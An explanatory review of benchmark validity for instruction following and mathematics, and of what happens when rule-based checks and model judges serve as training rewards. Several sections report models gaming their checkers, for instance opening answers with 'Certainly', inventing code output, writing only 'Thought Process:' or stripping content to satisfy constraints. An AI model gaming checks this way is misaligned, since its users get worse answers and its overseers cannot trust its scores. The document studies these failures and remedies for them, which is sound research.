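Eight of the ten models gained on Nvidia's assistant in the human ratings, while the median change in benchmark progress was only 2 points. The correlation between the two changes was −0.19, indistinguishable from zero. For IFBench alone, the correlation calculated from the printed scores was −0.17.

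The MiniMax-trained model shows that a benchmark average can mislead. Its GPQA score fell from 48.3% to 4.7%, mostly because of formatting rather than lost scientific knowledge. Of its 1,584 answers, 1,435 lacked the "Answer:" line that the scoring program looks for, up from 80 in the first stage. On MMLU-Pro, a broad knowledge test with a different extraction program, its score rose slightly, from 59.2% to 61.0%. People also liked the model more than before. Its safety had worsened, but neither the capability benchmarks nor the votes showed this.

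A person reading an explanation can find the conclusion without the missing line, but the new version would be nearly useless to a company whose software reads everything after "Answer:". The GPQA score was therefore a poor measure of scientific knowledge, but it accurately indicated how badly the new version would work for that company.

The result does not establish that benchmark improvements are useless to people. Most of the changes were small, and each human rating had a 95% interval of roughly 40 points or more in either direction, so random error could hide a real relationship. A single model can also greatly change the correlation. In the second stage, the correlation between IFBench scores and human ratings was 0.49 for all ten models but would have been 0.90 without the MiniMax-trained one. Excluding a model after seeing the data is not a sound way to estimate a correlation, but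 the size of the change shows that ten models are too few for a reliable estimate.

### What voters reward

When a score and a human vote disagree, the vote may be wrong. In the first stage of *RSI Arena*, the longer answer won 72% of the votes that had a winner. Its share rose from 57% when the two answers were similar in length to 81% when one was more than 6.7 times as long. Lists and bold type also seemed to attract votes.

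Huang and colleagues therefore calculated a second set of ratings with "style control", which estimates how people would vote if the two answers had the same length and amount of formatting. This narrowed the gap between the best and worst trained models from 365 to 208 points. Nvidia's assistant led the GPT-6 Astra-trained model by 21 points before the adjustment and was level with it afterward. The estimated correlation for IFBench fell from 0.57 to 0.38, so the choice of human rating matters about as much as the choice of checker did in the mathematics comparisons. Liu and colleagues used Chatbot Arena's style-controlled ranking, so IFEval's high correlation is unlikely to be explained by both measures favoring longer answers.

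Style control has its own weakness, because a longer answer may win by including needed detail. Adjusting for length then removes part of the quality that the votes were supposed to measure. The DeepSeek-trained model's median answer in the first stage was only 61 tokens, perhaps 45 words, which people who ask for advice or an analysis will often find too short to be useful. Without an adjustment, however, a developer can raise a model's rating by padding its answers.

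One agent concluded from its votes that length was "the only lever" and changed its instructions and training data to produce longer answers. The DeepSeek-trained model's answers became about eight times as long, and it had the largest gain in rating. But the Step-trained model gained 98 points without its answers getting longer, and the Astra-trained model kept its place with much shorter answers. The voters were therefore responding to more than length.

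Voters may also miss errors. Someone who asks a model to explain a proof may not know enough to find the mistake in it, and Huang and colleagues cite earlier research showing that people notice fewer errors in confident answers. A program that compares the final answer with a correct reference avoids both problems, so it judges correctness better than most voters on mathematics problems with known answers.

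The voters may not represent a buyer's users, either. Ni and colleagues found that prompts on Chatbot Arena were more often technical than questions people ask elsewhere on the web. The visitors to *RSI Arena* included people attending a research conference on language models. Liu and colleagues say they used Chatbot Arena because nothing better was available, and warn that it is not a true gold standard because its data collection is opaque and it may be biased. A correlation of 0.919 with Chatbot Arena's ranking is good evidence of what its visitors prefer, but weaker evidence of what a hospital or law firm needs.

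### How often benchmark designers check validity

Few benchmark designers collect evidence on whether their scores agree with human judgment or success at real tasks. Bean and colleagues selected 445 benchmarks from 46,114 conference papers published between 2018 and 2024. They had 29 experts review the benchmarks and record what evidence the designers of each one gave that their measurement was valid.

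| Evidence or practice | Share of benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Some argument or evidence for construct validity | 53.4% |
| Comparison with other benchmarks of similar abilities | 35.2% |
| Comparison with human performance | 32.4% |
| Comparison with a more realistic setting | 31.2% |
| Uncertainty estimates or statistical tests | 16.0% |

The first figure is generous because it includes papers whose authors only suggested that their design captured users' intentions better. The fourth is closest to what a buyer needs, but more than two thirds of the benchmarks had nothing like it. Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks. The reviewers also had to make difficult judgments, and two reviewers coding the same paper agreed only moderately (average kappa 0.52), so differences of a few points between rows mean little.

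The last row helps explain why so many small leads on leaderboards go unchallenged.

In their review, Bean and colleagues use AIME to show why benchmark designers should consider how well their problems represent the ability they want to measure. Students take AIME without a calculator, so its problems use numbers that keep the arithmetic manageable. A benchmark built from these problems would not show whether a model makes mistakes with larger numbers, such as those in engineering calculations. Bean and colleagues also note that models did significantly worse on newly written problems like those in GSM8K, probably because the originals had leaked into their training data. GSM8K scores therefore overstate how well these models will do even on other grade-school problems.

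The review covers papers from leading academic conferences, so it leaves out benchmarks that companies release on their own. It also ends in 2024, before IFBench appeared. Designers of newer benchmarks may do better, but the IFBench comparison described earlier used GPT-4.1's ratings rather than human judgments or performance on real work.

Desai and colleagues also found that benchmarks with the same scoring format, such as multiple choice or a model judge, tended to rank models alike, and that a shared format predicted agreement about twice as strongly as a shared concept did. This may partly explain why WildBench and Arena-Hard agree so well with votes, since both the benchmarks and the votes are based on comparing or rating complete, free-form answers. A designer who claims to measure instruction following could easily check for this effect by testing the same requests in two formats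 and seeing whether the ranking of models changes.

### Success at users' tasks

None of these correlations shows that a model with a higher score completes more of its users' tasks. A vote records which of two answers a visitor preferred, usually within minutes of reading them, but not whether the advice worked, the code ran the next day or the client accepted the report.

Constraint scores are most closely related to success at real tasks when software needs the required format, such as JSON. They are less closely related for a ban on commas, and even less so for many of IFBench's contrived constraints. A single pass rate combines all of them, so a buyer who needs JSON would learn more from the pass rate for JSON alone.

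Arena, the organisation behind Chatbot Arena, now collects data that come closer to measuring success. In its *Agent Arena*, real users ask models to write code, debug projects, research questions on the web and create documents over many steps. Arena rates the models on five signals from these sessions and calculates what each session cost. Some models with lower advertised prices cost more in practice, because they took more steps or users needed more turns to get what they wanted. Benchmarks that score one response per prompt can't measure these extra steps and turns.

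In such sessions, users choose their own tasks and may give harder work to models they trust, which would make a good model look worse. A user who stops replying may be satisfied or may have given up. Despite these drawbacks, comparing constraint scores with session results would test the scores' practical value better than comparing them with chat votes.

A convincing study would record the IFEval, IFBench and mathematics scores of a few dozen models, then give the models the same set of real tasks and have people who did not know which model had done the work judge whether each result was usable. Researchers would need to test whether a constraint score improves predictions of success that already use other benchmarks, and whether it still helps among models of similar strength. A simple correlation between scores and success would not be enough, because general ability could produce it.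 The studies of human rankings described here do not include such a test, so they support using the scores to rule out weak models more than to choose between two strong ones.

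## What happens when the checks are used as training rewards

Developers also use both kinds of check as rewards in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which trains the model to produce responses that pass. A pass rate that tracked answer quality before this training may stop tracking it afterwards, because the model has had many thousands of chances to find responses that pass without being good.

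### How a verdict changes the model

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, divide each round of training into four steps:

1. The model writes several responses to the same prompt, often 8 or 16.
2. The checker gives each response a reward, usually 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail.
3. The training software compares each reward with the group's average.
4. It adjusts the model's parameters so that responses with above-average rewards become more likely and the others less likely.

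A widely used version of this method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), calculates an advantage for each response i:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean reward) / (standard deviation of the rewards).

Suppose the prompt is "Explain photosynthesis and include exactly five numbers", and the model writes eight responses. One is an explanation that contains five numbers, one is only "0 1 2 3 4", and the other six are good explanations with too few numbers. Two responses pass, so the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. The passing explanation and the bare list each get an advantage of about 1.7, while the six good explanations each get about −0.6. The update therefore makes the bare list more likely and the six explanations less likely.

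Over many rounds of training, a shortcut that always passes the check can displace a good habit that often fails it. If 90% of responses are explanations, a fifth of which pass, and 10% are bare lists, which all pass, the mean reward is 0.28. Explanations average 0.2, below the mean, and lists get 1, so training favors lists. Training also reinforces the explanations that pass, so the model could instead learn to count the numbers in its explanations, but that is probably harder to learn than writing a list.

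Gupta and Joshi write that GRPO "amplifies whatever the verifier accepts". The model learns nothing from a group whose responses all pass or all fail, because all the advantages are then zero.

### Higher constraint scores, worse answers

Pyatkin and colleagues used constraint checks as rewards to train a version of Tülu 3 8B. Ai2 had already trained this version with direct preference optimization (DPO), which uses pairs of responses in which one is preferred, but not yet with RLVR. (The finished Tülu 3 8B scores slightly higher on both constraint benchmarks.) Pyatkin's team checked how the training affected the model's ordinary answers using AlpacaEval 2, in which a model judge compares responses to general user requests.

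| Tülu 3 8B | IFEval | IFBench | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before (DPO version) | 81.1 | 25.5 | 33.5 |
| Trained on constraint checks | 92.2 | 44.6 | 21.3 |
| Trained on constraint checks and a preference reward | 86.1 | 30 | 31.6 |

Training on the checks alone raised both constraint scores but cut the AlpacaEval 2 score by more than a third. GPT-4.1 also rated the original model's answers to the IFEval and IFBench requests above the trained model's. The trained model was still generally competent, since its GSM8K score only fell from 84.3 to 83.2. This training produced the keyword-filled response about flower prices.

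The last row shows an attempted repair. Pyatkin and colleagues added a preference model, which predicts how much people would like a response. If V is the constraint reward and S the preference model's score, the new reward is

- V + 1 if V > 0 and S > 7
- V − 0.5 if V > 0 and S ≤ 7
- V if V ≤ 0.

A score of 7 was about average, so a passing response gained reward if it was better than average and lost reward if it was worse. This recovered most of the loss on AlpacaEval 2 but kept only about a quarter of the gain on IFBench. Shorter training may explain some of the drop on IFBench, because the repaired model had trained for 1,100 steps, while typical runs in the paper lasted about 2,000.

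In October 2026, Yoon and colleagues ran a similar experiment on five model configurations: Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B, each with and without extended reasoning, and the DPO version of Tülu 3 8B. They trained on about 95,000 prompts with one to five constraints each. Average constraint satisfaction on IFBench rose from 26.98% to 44.93%, but response quality, as rated by GPT-5.6 Sol, fell in all five configurations, from an average of 4.51 to 2.96 out of 10.

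One task was to define preludes, caprichos, romances and ballads in a list with "!?!?" in place of bullet points. The original model defined all four but did not use the special bullets. It failed the check and got a quality rating of 5. After training, the model wrote only the four names, each after "!?!?". It passed the check, and its rating fell to 1.

The constraints do not explain most of this decline. Yoon and colleagues found that quality fell by 1.26 points on average even on prompts where a model had passed the check both before and after training. On these prompts, the models had already written better responses that met the same constraints. Because both responses satisfied the constraint, this comparison also avoids much of the problem with judges who do not know about it. Where the model had failed before training and passed afterwards, quality fell by 2.05 points.

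Quality fell most for constraints on individual words, which were hardest for the original models. Compliance with these constraints also rose most, and the responses became much shorter. This is what we would expect if dropping content is an easier way to pass than learning to write a full answer under the constraint.

Released models show a similar pattern. Yoon and colleagues compared the DPO and RLVR versions of three models in Ai2's OLMo 3 family. In every pair, the RLVR version met more constraints but gave lower-quality answers. Ai2's training also included other tasks, so this comparison alone cannot show that the constraint rewards caused the drop in quality, but the controlled experiments make it likely.

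### A reward that depends on the request

Yoon and colleagues trace the problem to a missing term. For a request x, a constraint c and a response y, Bayes' rule gives

p(y | x, c) ∝ p(c | x, y) × p(y | x).

The first factor on the right is the probability that the response satisfies the constraint, and the checker's verdict stands in for it. The second is the probability of the response given the request alone. A reward based only on the checker omits the second factor, so a full explanation and the single word "config" receive the same reward if both pass.

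The model from before training can provide an estimate. Given only the request, it assigns a probability to each token of the response. The response's likelihood score, ℓ, is the average logarithm of these probabilities. An unexpected reply such as "config" tends to score low.

Simply adding this likelihood to the reward created a new shortcut, because repetitive text is easy to predict. With this reward, Qwen3-1.7B's average response grew from 485 to 1,677 tokens, much of it repetition, and its quality fell from 3.98 to 1.91, below the 2.16 it reached after training on constraint checks alone.

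Their method, Calibrated Likelihood for Instruction Following (CALIF), therefore rewards a range of likelihoods instead of the highest possible one. Before training begins, the model answers each request once with the constraint and once without it. Let ℓ₀ and ℓ₁ be the likelihood scores of these two answers, and let v be the share of constraints that a new response passes. If ℓ₀ ≤ ℓ₁, the reward is

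- v if ℓ < ℓ₀
- v + α if ℓ₀ ≤ ℓ ≤ ℓ₁ and v > 0
- 0 if ℓ₀ ≤ ℓ ≤ ℓ₁ and v = 0
- 0 if ℓ > ℓ₁.

If the constrained answer is the more likely one (ℓ₀ > ℓ₁), there is no bonus, and the reward is v up to ℓ₁ and 0 above it.

Yoon and colleagues set the bonus α to 0.1, compared with a reward of 1 for passing. Once a model passes reliably, this small bonus alone determines which responses become more likely. For example, if all eight responses in a group pass and four of them earn the bonus, the rewards are 1.1 and 1.0. Subtracting the group's mean and dividing by its standard deviation turns these into advantages of +1 and −1.

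The table gives averages over the five configurations. The last two columns show the change in quality on prompts where the trained model passed, split by whether the original model had also passed.

| | Constraint satisfaction | Response quality | Change if it passed before | Change if it failed before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 26.98% | 4.51 | – | – |
| Constraint checks only | 44.93% | 2.96 | −1.26 | −2.05 |
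| CALIF | 34.64% | 4.59 | +0.01 | −0.28 |

CALIF kept about 43% of the gain in constraint satisfaction and avoided the loss of quality. It also did well on three other benchmarks, which grade responses against lists of criteria instead of using the training checkers. CALIF beat the original model in 40 of 45 comparisons, each of one model on one measure, while training on constraint checks alone did so in only 14.

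A simpler remedy is to penalise the model for moving away from its starting behaviour, often with a KL penalty, which grows as the trained model's probabilities diverge from the original's. For Qwen3-1.7B, a penalty strong enough to preserve quality left constraint satisfaction at 23.00%, barely above the original 22.22%, while CALIF reached 28.78% at about the same quality. The penalty discourages all changes, including those needed to obey constraints.

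CALIF depends on the original model answering requests reasonably well, because that model's answers set the range. The largest model in these experiments had 8 billion parameters, so it is unclear how well CALIF would work on a frontier model. CALIF's average quality of 4.59 shows that it preserved mediocre answers more than it improved them.

### How random errors affect training

Answer matching rewards something the user wants, so its main risk in training comes from wrong verdicts. With ρ⁺ for the false positive rate and ρ⁻ for the false negative rate, a correct response earns 1 − ρ⁻ on average and an incorrect one earns ρ⁺. The difference is

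J = 1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻,

which statisticians call Youden's index. It is 1 for a perfect checker and 0 for one that passes correct and incorrect responses equally often. Gupta and Joshi cite error rates for a rule-based checker and a model judge on MATH-500, which give the following values.

| | False positive rate | False negative rate | Average reward if correct | Average reward if incorrect | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
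| Rule-based checker | 0% | 10.4% | 0.896 | 0 | 0.896 |
| Model judge | 33.6% | 16.2% | 0.838 | 0.336 | 0.502 |

Rad and colleagues worked out what J means for training with GRPO. In the simplest case, with one type of correct response and one type of incorrect response, the probability p of an incorrect response changes at the rate

dp/dt = −η (J/σ) p²(1 − p)²,

where η is the size of the training steps and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. Everything except J is positive, so the sign of J decides the direction. If J is above 0, incorrect responses die out. If it is below 0, they take over.

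The size of J affects how fast training progresses. When half of the responses are correct, this formula implies that training with the rule-based checker would progress at about 90% of the speed of training with a perfect one, and training with the model judge at about 51%. Rad and colleagues predict that both would eventually reach the same accuracy.

The theory was tested by training Qwen2.5-3B on Python problems and flipping some of the verdicts at random. The original model solved about 12.8% of a separate set of problems. Each result below is an average over five runs.

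| J | False positive rate | False negative rate | Problems solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.16% |

The sign of J predicted the direction correctly, and a model could learn even when the checker rejected 70% of its correct programs. False positives did more harm than false negatives at the same J. The runs ended before the models trained on noisy rewards caught up, so the experiment doesn't confirm that they would have. The theory predicts that they would not catch up under a KL penalty, because the weaker signal would then leave them at a lower final accuracy.

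### Errors that a model can learn to trigger

This analysis assumes that errors occur at random. A real program makes the same mistake on every response of the same kind, and a model can learn to produce such responses. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, 2026) tested the difference with sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, for which they had a perfect checker. They built specific mistakes into copies of the checker and trained two models for 500 steps with each copy. Both models started at roughly 20% accuracy.

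| Mistake built into the checker | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo 3 7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Rejects half of correct answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Accepts half of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects correct answers that use a common LaTeX marker | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any response containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
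| Accepts any response containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Most of the random errors lowered scores by a few points, but rejecting half of OLMo's correct answers lowered its score by 13.5 points. Consistently rejecting correct answers that contained a LaTeX marker did little harm, because the models learned to avoid the marker. In an extreme version, the checker rejected every answer in English. Qwen learned to do arithmetic in Chinese, and OLMo inserted repeated English words that confused the language detector. Both models still improved at arithmetic, but an English-speaking user would not have welcomed either change, and measuring accuracy alone would not have revealed them.

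Consistent false positives did far more damage. When the word "Certainly" triggered them, the model learned to open with that word and otherwise continued to solve the problem. Soon nearly every response passed, the advantages shrank to zero, and learning stalled. When "python" triggered them, the model began to write code that it could not run, followed by an invented output. Few responses contained the word at first, so the checker's initial false positive rate was low and J was close to 1, even though training later collapsed.

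To predict which phrases are dangerous, Egashira and colleagues calculate a conditional advantage. Let Sₜ be the set of responses that contain phrase t, and let A\*(y) be the advantage response y would get from a perfect checker. Then

C(t) = the average of A\*(y) over the responses in Sₜ.

A positive value means that responses with the phrase tend to be better than average. They trained OLMo with checkers that accepted various three-word phrases:

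| Phrase | Share of responses before training | Conditional advantage | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | 0.27 | 68% |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | 0.21 | 72% |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |

The phrase "reason step by" came from the prompt, and the model eventually repeated the prompt instead of solving the problem. "Let me verify" was also associated with worse answers, but it was rarer and disappeared during training before the model could exploit it. A developer needs a perfect checker to calculate these figures, and with one available would have little reason to use a faulty one except to save money.

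The experiment with approximate answers is the most relevant to mathematics benchmarks, since many answer-matching programs allow for rounding. By about step 50, nearly every response was close enough to pass, so the reward no longer pushed the models to be more exact. Egashira and colleagues then accepted near misses on only one side of the correct answer. This checker made fewer mistakes at the start, so a comparison of error rates before training would have favoured it. But it led to lower final accuracy, especially for OLMo, apparently because the models learned to give answers that were too high or too low.

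A tolerance of 10% is far looser than any sensible mathematics checker allows. But even a relative tolerance of 0.0001, which one of the checkers in Xin's audit used, stalled training in a further test on Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a model that could already get close to the right answers. The risk is greater for long decimals than for AIME's whole-number answers, where a near miss is usually off by at least one.

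Using a perfect checker every tenth training step largely prevented the plateaus, but preventing the "python" collapse required using it every second step. The models usually kept the trigger and learned to combine it with correct reasoning.

### Errors in working checkers

These results suggest that answer-matching programs will slow training more often than ruin it, because they err mostly by rejecting correct answers. Xu and colleagues measured the slowdown while training two Qwen2.5 models with Prime Verifier. About 20% of all responses were correct answers that the program rejected. Early in training, the program accepted no response for half of the problems, while model judges accepted none for only 35%. For the 15% that account for the difference, the model had solved the problem at least once but learned nothing from it, because all its responses received a reward of 0.

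Their remedy, TinyV, is a model judge with 1.5 billion parameters that rechecks answers that Prime Verifier rejects. It added about 6% to training costs. The table compares the models' accuracy after training with and without TinyV. HardVerify-Math is a set of 250 problems that Xu and colleagues selected because their answers are hard for programs to check.

| Model and training reward | HardVerify-Math | MATH | AMC | Olympiad | Average |
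|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, Prime Verifier | 58.64% | 72.40% | 44.58% | 31.65% | 51.82% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, with TinyV | 68.68% | 73.40% | 43.37% | 32.40% | 54.46% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Prime Verifier | 62.65% | 79.80% | 48.19% | 38.04% | 57.17% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, with TinyV | 69.08% | 80.80% | 53.01% | 37.00% | 59.97% |

Nearly all of Qwen2.5-7B's average gain comes from HardVerify-Math, and its results on the other three sets hardly changed. Prime Verifier was also known to reject correct answers to the training problems, so the benefit would probably be smaller on an ordinary collection of problems. TinyV could introduce false positives, and Gupta and Joshi note that Xu and colleagues did not report how often it does.

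Model judges are riskier than rule-based programs as training rewards. Huang and colleagues found that model judges were more accurate on a fixed set of responses but easier for a model in training to exploit. Gupta and Joshi describe a judge that tended to approve responses that began like reasoning, and 94.26% of the outputs from the model trained with that judge became just "Thought Process:".

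Not every natural false positive has this effect. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) studied training on programming problems whose tests passed some faulty programs. Close to half of the reward that these gaps let through went to programs with real bugs, yet the models did not learn to produce more of them. Gupta and Joshi report that the gaps raised the training reward by 8.37 points but barely changed accuracy on other problems. A developer who watched only the training reward would have overestimated the model's progress, but the gaps would not have made the model worse.

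### Gains from random rewards

Random rewards have produced large gains, although they should teach a model nothing about mathematics because J is then 0. In an experiment that Gupta and Joshi summarise, rewarding responses at random raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for rewarding correct answers. Llama and OLMo 2 models gained little or got worse, and most of Qwen's gain vanished on AIME 2025.

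Researchers still disagree about the cause. Some suspect that Qwen had already seen the test problems. Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct 54.6% of MATH-500 problems when given 60% of each problem's text, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) builds on this explanation and investigates how meaningless rewards could switch a model from reasoning to recalling answers.

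Another explanation involves clipping, which limits how far one update can change the probability of a token. Clipping may affect common and rare tokens differently, so that random updates on average strengthen whatever the model already tends to do. For Qwen2.5-Math, that includes reasoning in code, which helps it solve problems. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) disputes this explanation. It finds that clipping mainly changes how varied a model's outputs are. According to Gupta and Joshi, it also finds that the bias is too small to explain the gains, which also appear in some models outside the Qwen family. The paper attributes the gains to the strength of the model instead. It also argues that the problems it used for training were new to Qwen2.5-Math, though it acknowledges that Qwen's developers reported possible contamination from MATH.

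The most recent evidence suggests that at least some of these gains don't depend on memorised problems. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) trained a version of OLMo 2 on "questions" made of random tokens, with rewards decided by coin toss. When the prompt also included an instruction to solve the mathematics problem, show the reasoning and put the answer on a marked line, the model's accuracy on real problems rose from 20.5% to as much as 68.5%. The results were sharply different without the instruction. Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B showed the same pattern.

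Neither the questions nor the rewards contained any mathematics, so the model must already have had most of the ability that the later test measured. Some of the gain may also come from learning to put answers where the scoring program looks for them. So a large rise in accuracy after RLVR does not prove that the model learned anything from the checker's verdicts. To find out how much the verdicts contributed, a developer can train a second copy with random rewards and compare the two, preferably on problems published after the original model's training data ended.

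### Comparing scores after training

When people compare two models' pass rates, they assume that a pass is worth about the same for both. Training on the check can break this assumption. In Yoon and colleagues' experiments, the models trained only on constraint checks had the highest IFBench scores but the lowest response quality, so someone choosing among the three versions by IFBench score would have picked one that gave worse answers than the untrained version.

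Training on the checks also limits how long evidence of their validity lasts. IFEval's high correlation with human votes was measured on models available in April 2025. If some developers have since trained more heavily on constraint checks than others, the benchmark may agree less well with votes today, even though its prompts and code have not changed. Yoon and colleagues observe that frontier models whose developers used reinforcement learning for instruction following, including DeepSeek V4 and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra, tend to satisfy constraints well but give low-quality responses.

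Answer matching should work better as a reward, because a model that learns to give more correct final answers is more useful to someone who needs those answers. The measured error rates of answer matching can still become outdated as the model changes how it writes. Gupta and Joshi recommend measuring them on the model's responses at the start and end of training, and testing on more than one family of models.

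For constraint checks, a developer could take prompts on which the model passes both before and after training and have people rate the two responses without knowing which is which. A few hundred ratings would easily reveal a drop as large as the 1.26 points that Yoon and colleagues found, which would not show up in the IFBench score.

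## Model judges, rubrics and proof checkers as supplements or replacements

A few hundred human ratings can show that a constraint score is misleading, but developers need grades for thousands of responses per model, and far more during training. They therefore use other automatic graders to check what fixed rules miss. A model judge can accept a correct answer in unfamiliar notation, or flag a response that never addressed the request. A proof checker can confirm every step of an argument. These graders also make mistakes, which are often harder to find than a miscounted word.

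### Rules first, then a model

Huang and colleagues tested a hybrid that, like TinyV, accepts every answer the rules pass and uses a language model to recheck only those they reject. Its recall was about 3 points higher than with the rules alone, and its precision stayed above 98%. The hybrid could also outperform a language model alone, because small models sometimes rejected easy matches after reasoning about them.

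In the published results, about 17% of the answers that Math-Verify rejected were correct. The 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model that the researchers used in training recovered 49% of these, and 68% of the rejected answers it accepted were correct. If Math-Verify passed 700 of 1,000 responses, all correctly, and rejected 300, of which 51 were correct, the model would recover 25 correct answers and accept 12 wrong ones. Adding the model would raise recall from 93% to 97% and lower precision from 100% to 98%.

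In training, the hybrid raised Qwen2.5-7B's average over six mathematics benchmarks to 57.3%, compared with 55.0% for the rules alone. It also added 25.7% to the training time. On general science questions, where rules miss more correct answers, the hybrid's lead was 3.6 points.

In the hybrid, the model rechecks every wrong answer that the rules reject, so the rules do nothing to reduce the model's false positives. This weakness is not visible in the averages above. In the example, the model accepts 12 of 249 wrong answers, or about 5%. If only 100 of the 1,000 responses were correct, the hybrid would pass about 97 correct answers and 43 wrong ones at the same error rates, and precision would fall to 69%.

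The choice of judge model therefore matters a lot. The lenient judge that Gupta and Joshi cite accepted a third of wrong answers on MATH-500. A stricter one in their survey, AceMath-7B-RM, accepted 2.0% of wrong answers and rejected 39.2% of correct ones on other test sets. The table estimates how each judge would perform as a second stage after the rule-based checker from the MATH-500 comparison. The estimates assume that the two stages make independent errors on correct answers and that the strict judge's rates would be the same on MATH-500. Higher values of J, Youden's index, are better.

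| Grader | False positive rate | False negative rate | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules alone | 0% | 10.4% | 0.896 |
| Rules, then the lenient judge | 33.6% | 1.7% | 0.647 |
| Rules, then the strict judge | 2.0% | 4.1% | 0.939 |

The strict judge rejects so many correct answers that it would look worse than the rules if used alone, but it is the better choice as a second stage because the rules have already accepted most of those answers.

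Models trained to compare answers tend to be strict. *VerifyBench* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses expert-labelled responses to about 4,000 university-level and competition questions in mathematics, physics, chemistry and biology. With the full response as input and the verdict limited to 8 tokens, the specialised xVerify-8B-I had 90.0% accuracy and 85.5% recall, while the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had lower accuracy (83.5%) but higher recall (93.7%). On mathematics, the specialised model accepted only 55.8% of the correct answers.

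These profiles depend on the settings. When Li and colleagues allowed verdicts of up to 4,000 tokens, the general model's recall dropped to 75.9%, below the specialised model's. Evaluators who report only the judge's name therefore omit a setting that can change recall by 18 points.

Testing a judge only on ordinary responses is also not enough, because some judges accept empty or content-free ones. Huang and colleagues trained their small model further on answer comparison, which raised its recall on the rejected answers from 49% to 62% and its precision from 68% to 73%. But the improved judge did worse than the original as a training reward. The model in training learned to exploit it, and that model's best benchmark average was 55.6%. Another specialised judge, which returned a verdict without writing any reasoning first, showed no such problem. Developers can easily screen for the weakness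 by adding blank and irrelevant responses to a judge's test set.

### Splitting a request into criteria

An open-ended request has no reference answer, so evaluators often write a rubric, a list of criteria that a judge grades separately. *FollowBench* (2023) adds up to five constraints to an initial instruction, one at a time, to find the point at which a model starts to fail. The constraints concern content, situation, style, format or examples, so a word counter can't check many of them. Harada and colleagues point out that the part of the benchmark that mixes different kinds of constraint has only 17 prompts at each level, and that models sometimes did better with more constraints than with fewer.

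Some instructions have parts that depend on one another. Wen, Ke and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Complex Instruction-Following with Multiple Constraints Composition*, present ComplexBench, which has 1,150 instructions and 5,306 handwritten yes-or-no questions for grading them. One instruction asks for a description of a painting, in English if the painting contains an animal and in Chinese otherwise. The painting is the Mona Lisa, so the description should be in Chinese. If a model chooses the wrong branch, every question about that branch counts as failed, however well the model wrote the English text. With r_q as the verdict on question q (1 for yes, 0 for no), the final verdict is

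r′_q = r_q × (the product of r_p over all questions p on which q depends).

Many of the questions ask whether the response is helpful or factually correct, which a constraint check leaves out entirely.

He, Li and colleagues (2025), in *AdvancedIF*, had experts write 1,645 prompts, most of them the last turn of a longer conversation, with up to 20 criteria for each. OpenAI's o3-mini grades the criteria, and a response passes only if it meets them all. In one example from the paper, the user asks for five to eight hikes in the Ozarks, ordered from shortest to longest, with the time for each in a fixed format. The user also wants two trails from the previous reply replaced and the headers in bold, italics and underline. The model's response met six of the seven criteria but only made the headers bold, so it would fail.

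None of the seven criteria checks whether the trails exist or whether the times are right. To isolate instruction following, He and colleagues deliberately avoided prompts that also test factual accuracy. That is reasonable for a benchmark, but it means a rubric can have the same validity gap as a word count, because a response can pass with an invented trail and a perfectly formatted time.

Requiring a response to meet every criterion also compounds the judge's mistakes. If a judge correctly recognises a met criterion 95% of the time, and its errors are independent, a perfect response passes a seven-item rubric about 70% of the time (0.95⁷). For AdvancedIF's prompts about system instructions, which average almost ten criteria, the figure is about 60%. GPT-5, the best model in the paper, scored 77.9%, and some of its failures may well be judging errors. On a separate set of human-labelled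 responses, o3-mini agreed only moderately with people, with an F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) of 0.723.

### How well judges agree with people

In *IF-RewardBench*, Wen, Niu and colleagues (2026) collected 6,011 responses to 842 instructions and had people label whether each response met each constraint, except where a script could decide. They then compared the judgments of 22 models with these labels, and had a second group of people do the same task. Each judge also ranked responses to the same instruction. The last column gives Kendall's correlation with the correct ranking, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no relation.

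| Judge | F1 on met constraints | F1 on violated constraints | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.923 | 0.744 | 0.755 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.909 | 0.681 | 0.609 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.887 | 0.610 | 0.525 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.882 | 0.496 | 0.395 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.853 | 0.336 | 0.285 |

The responses met 74.6% of the constraints, so a judge that always answered "met" would score about 0.85 in the first column, as high as Qwen3-32B. The judges differ mainly in how well they notice violations. If ties are ignored, a ranking correlation of 0.609 means Gemini 3 Pro ordered about 80% of pairs correctly, compared with 88% for people. These pairs were clear-cut, since one response always met every constraint that the other did and at least one more.

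Judges did best on numerical and format constraints, and fell furthest behind people on style and on fitting a described situation. This limits the benefit of combining judges with rules, because programs can already check most numbers and formats, and evaluators need judges most for the kinds of constraints on which judges are weakest.

Most of the models ranked responses better when they graded each constraint than when they compared whole responses. Gemini 3 Flash's correlation was 0.572 with the first method and 0.513 with the second. Dedicated reward models, which resemble the preference models that developers add to constraint rewards, all scored below 0.2 on whole responses.

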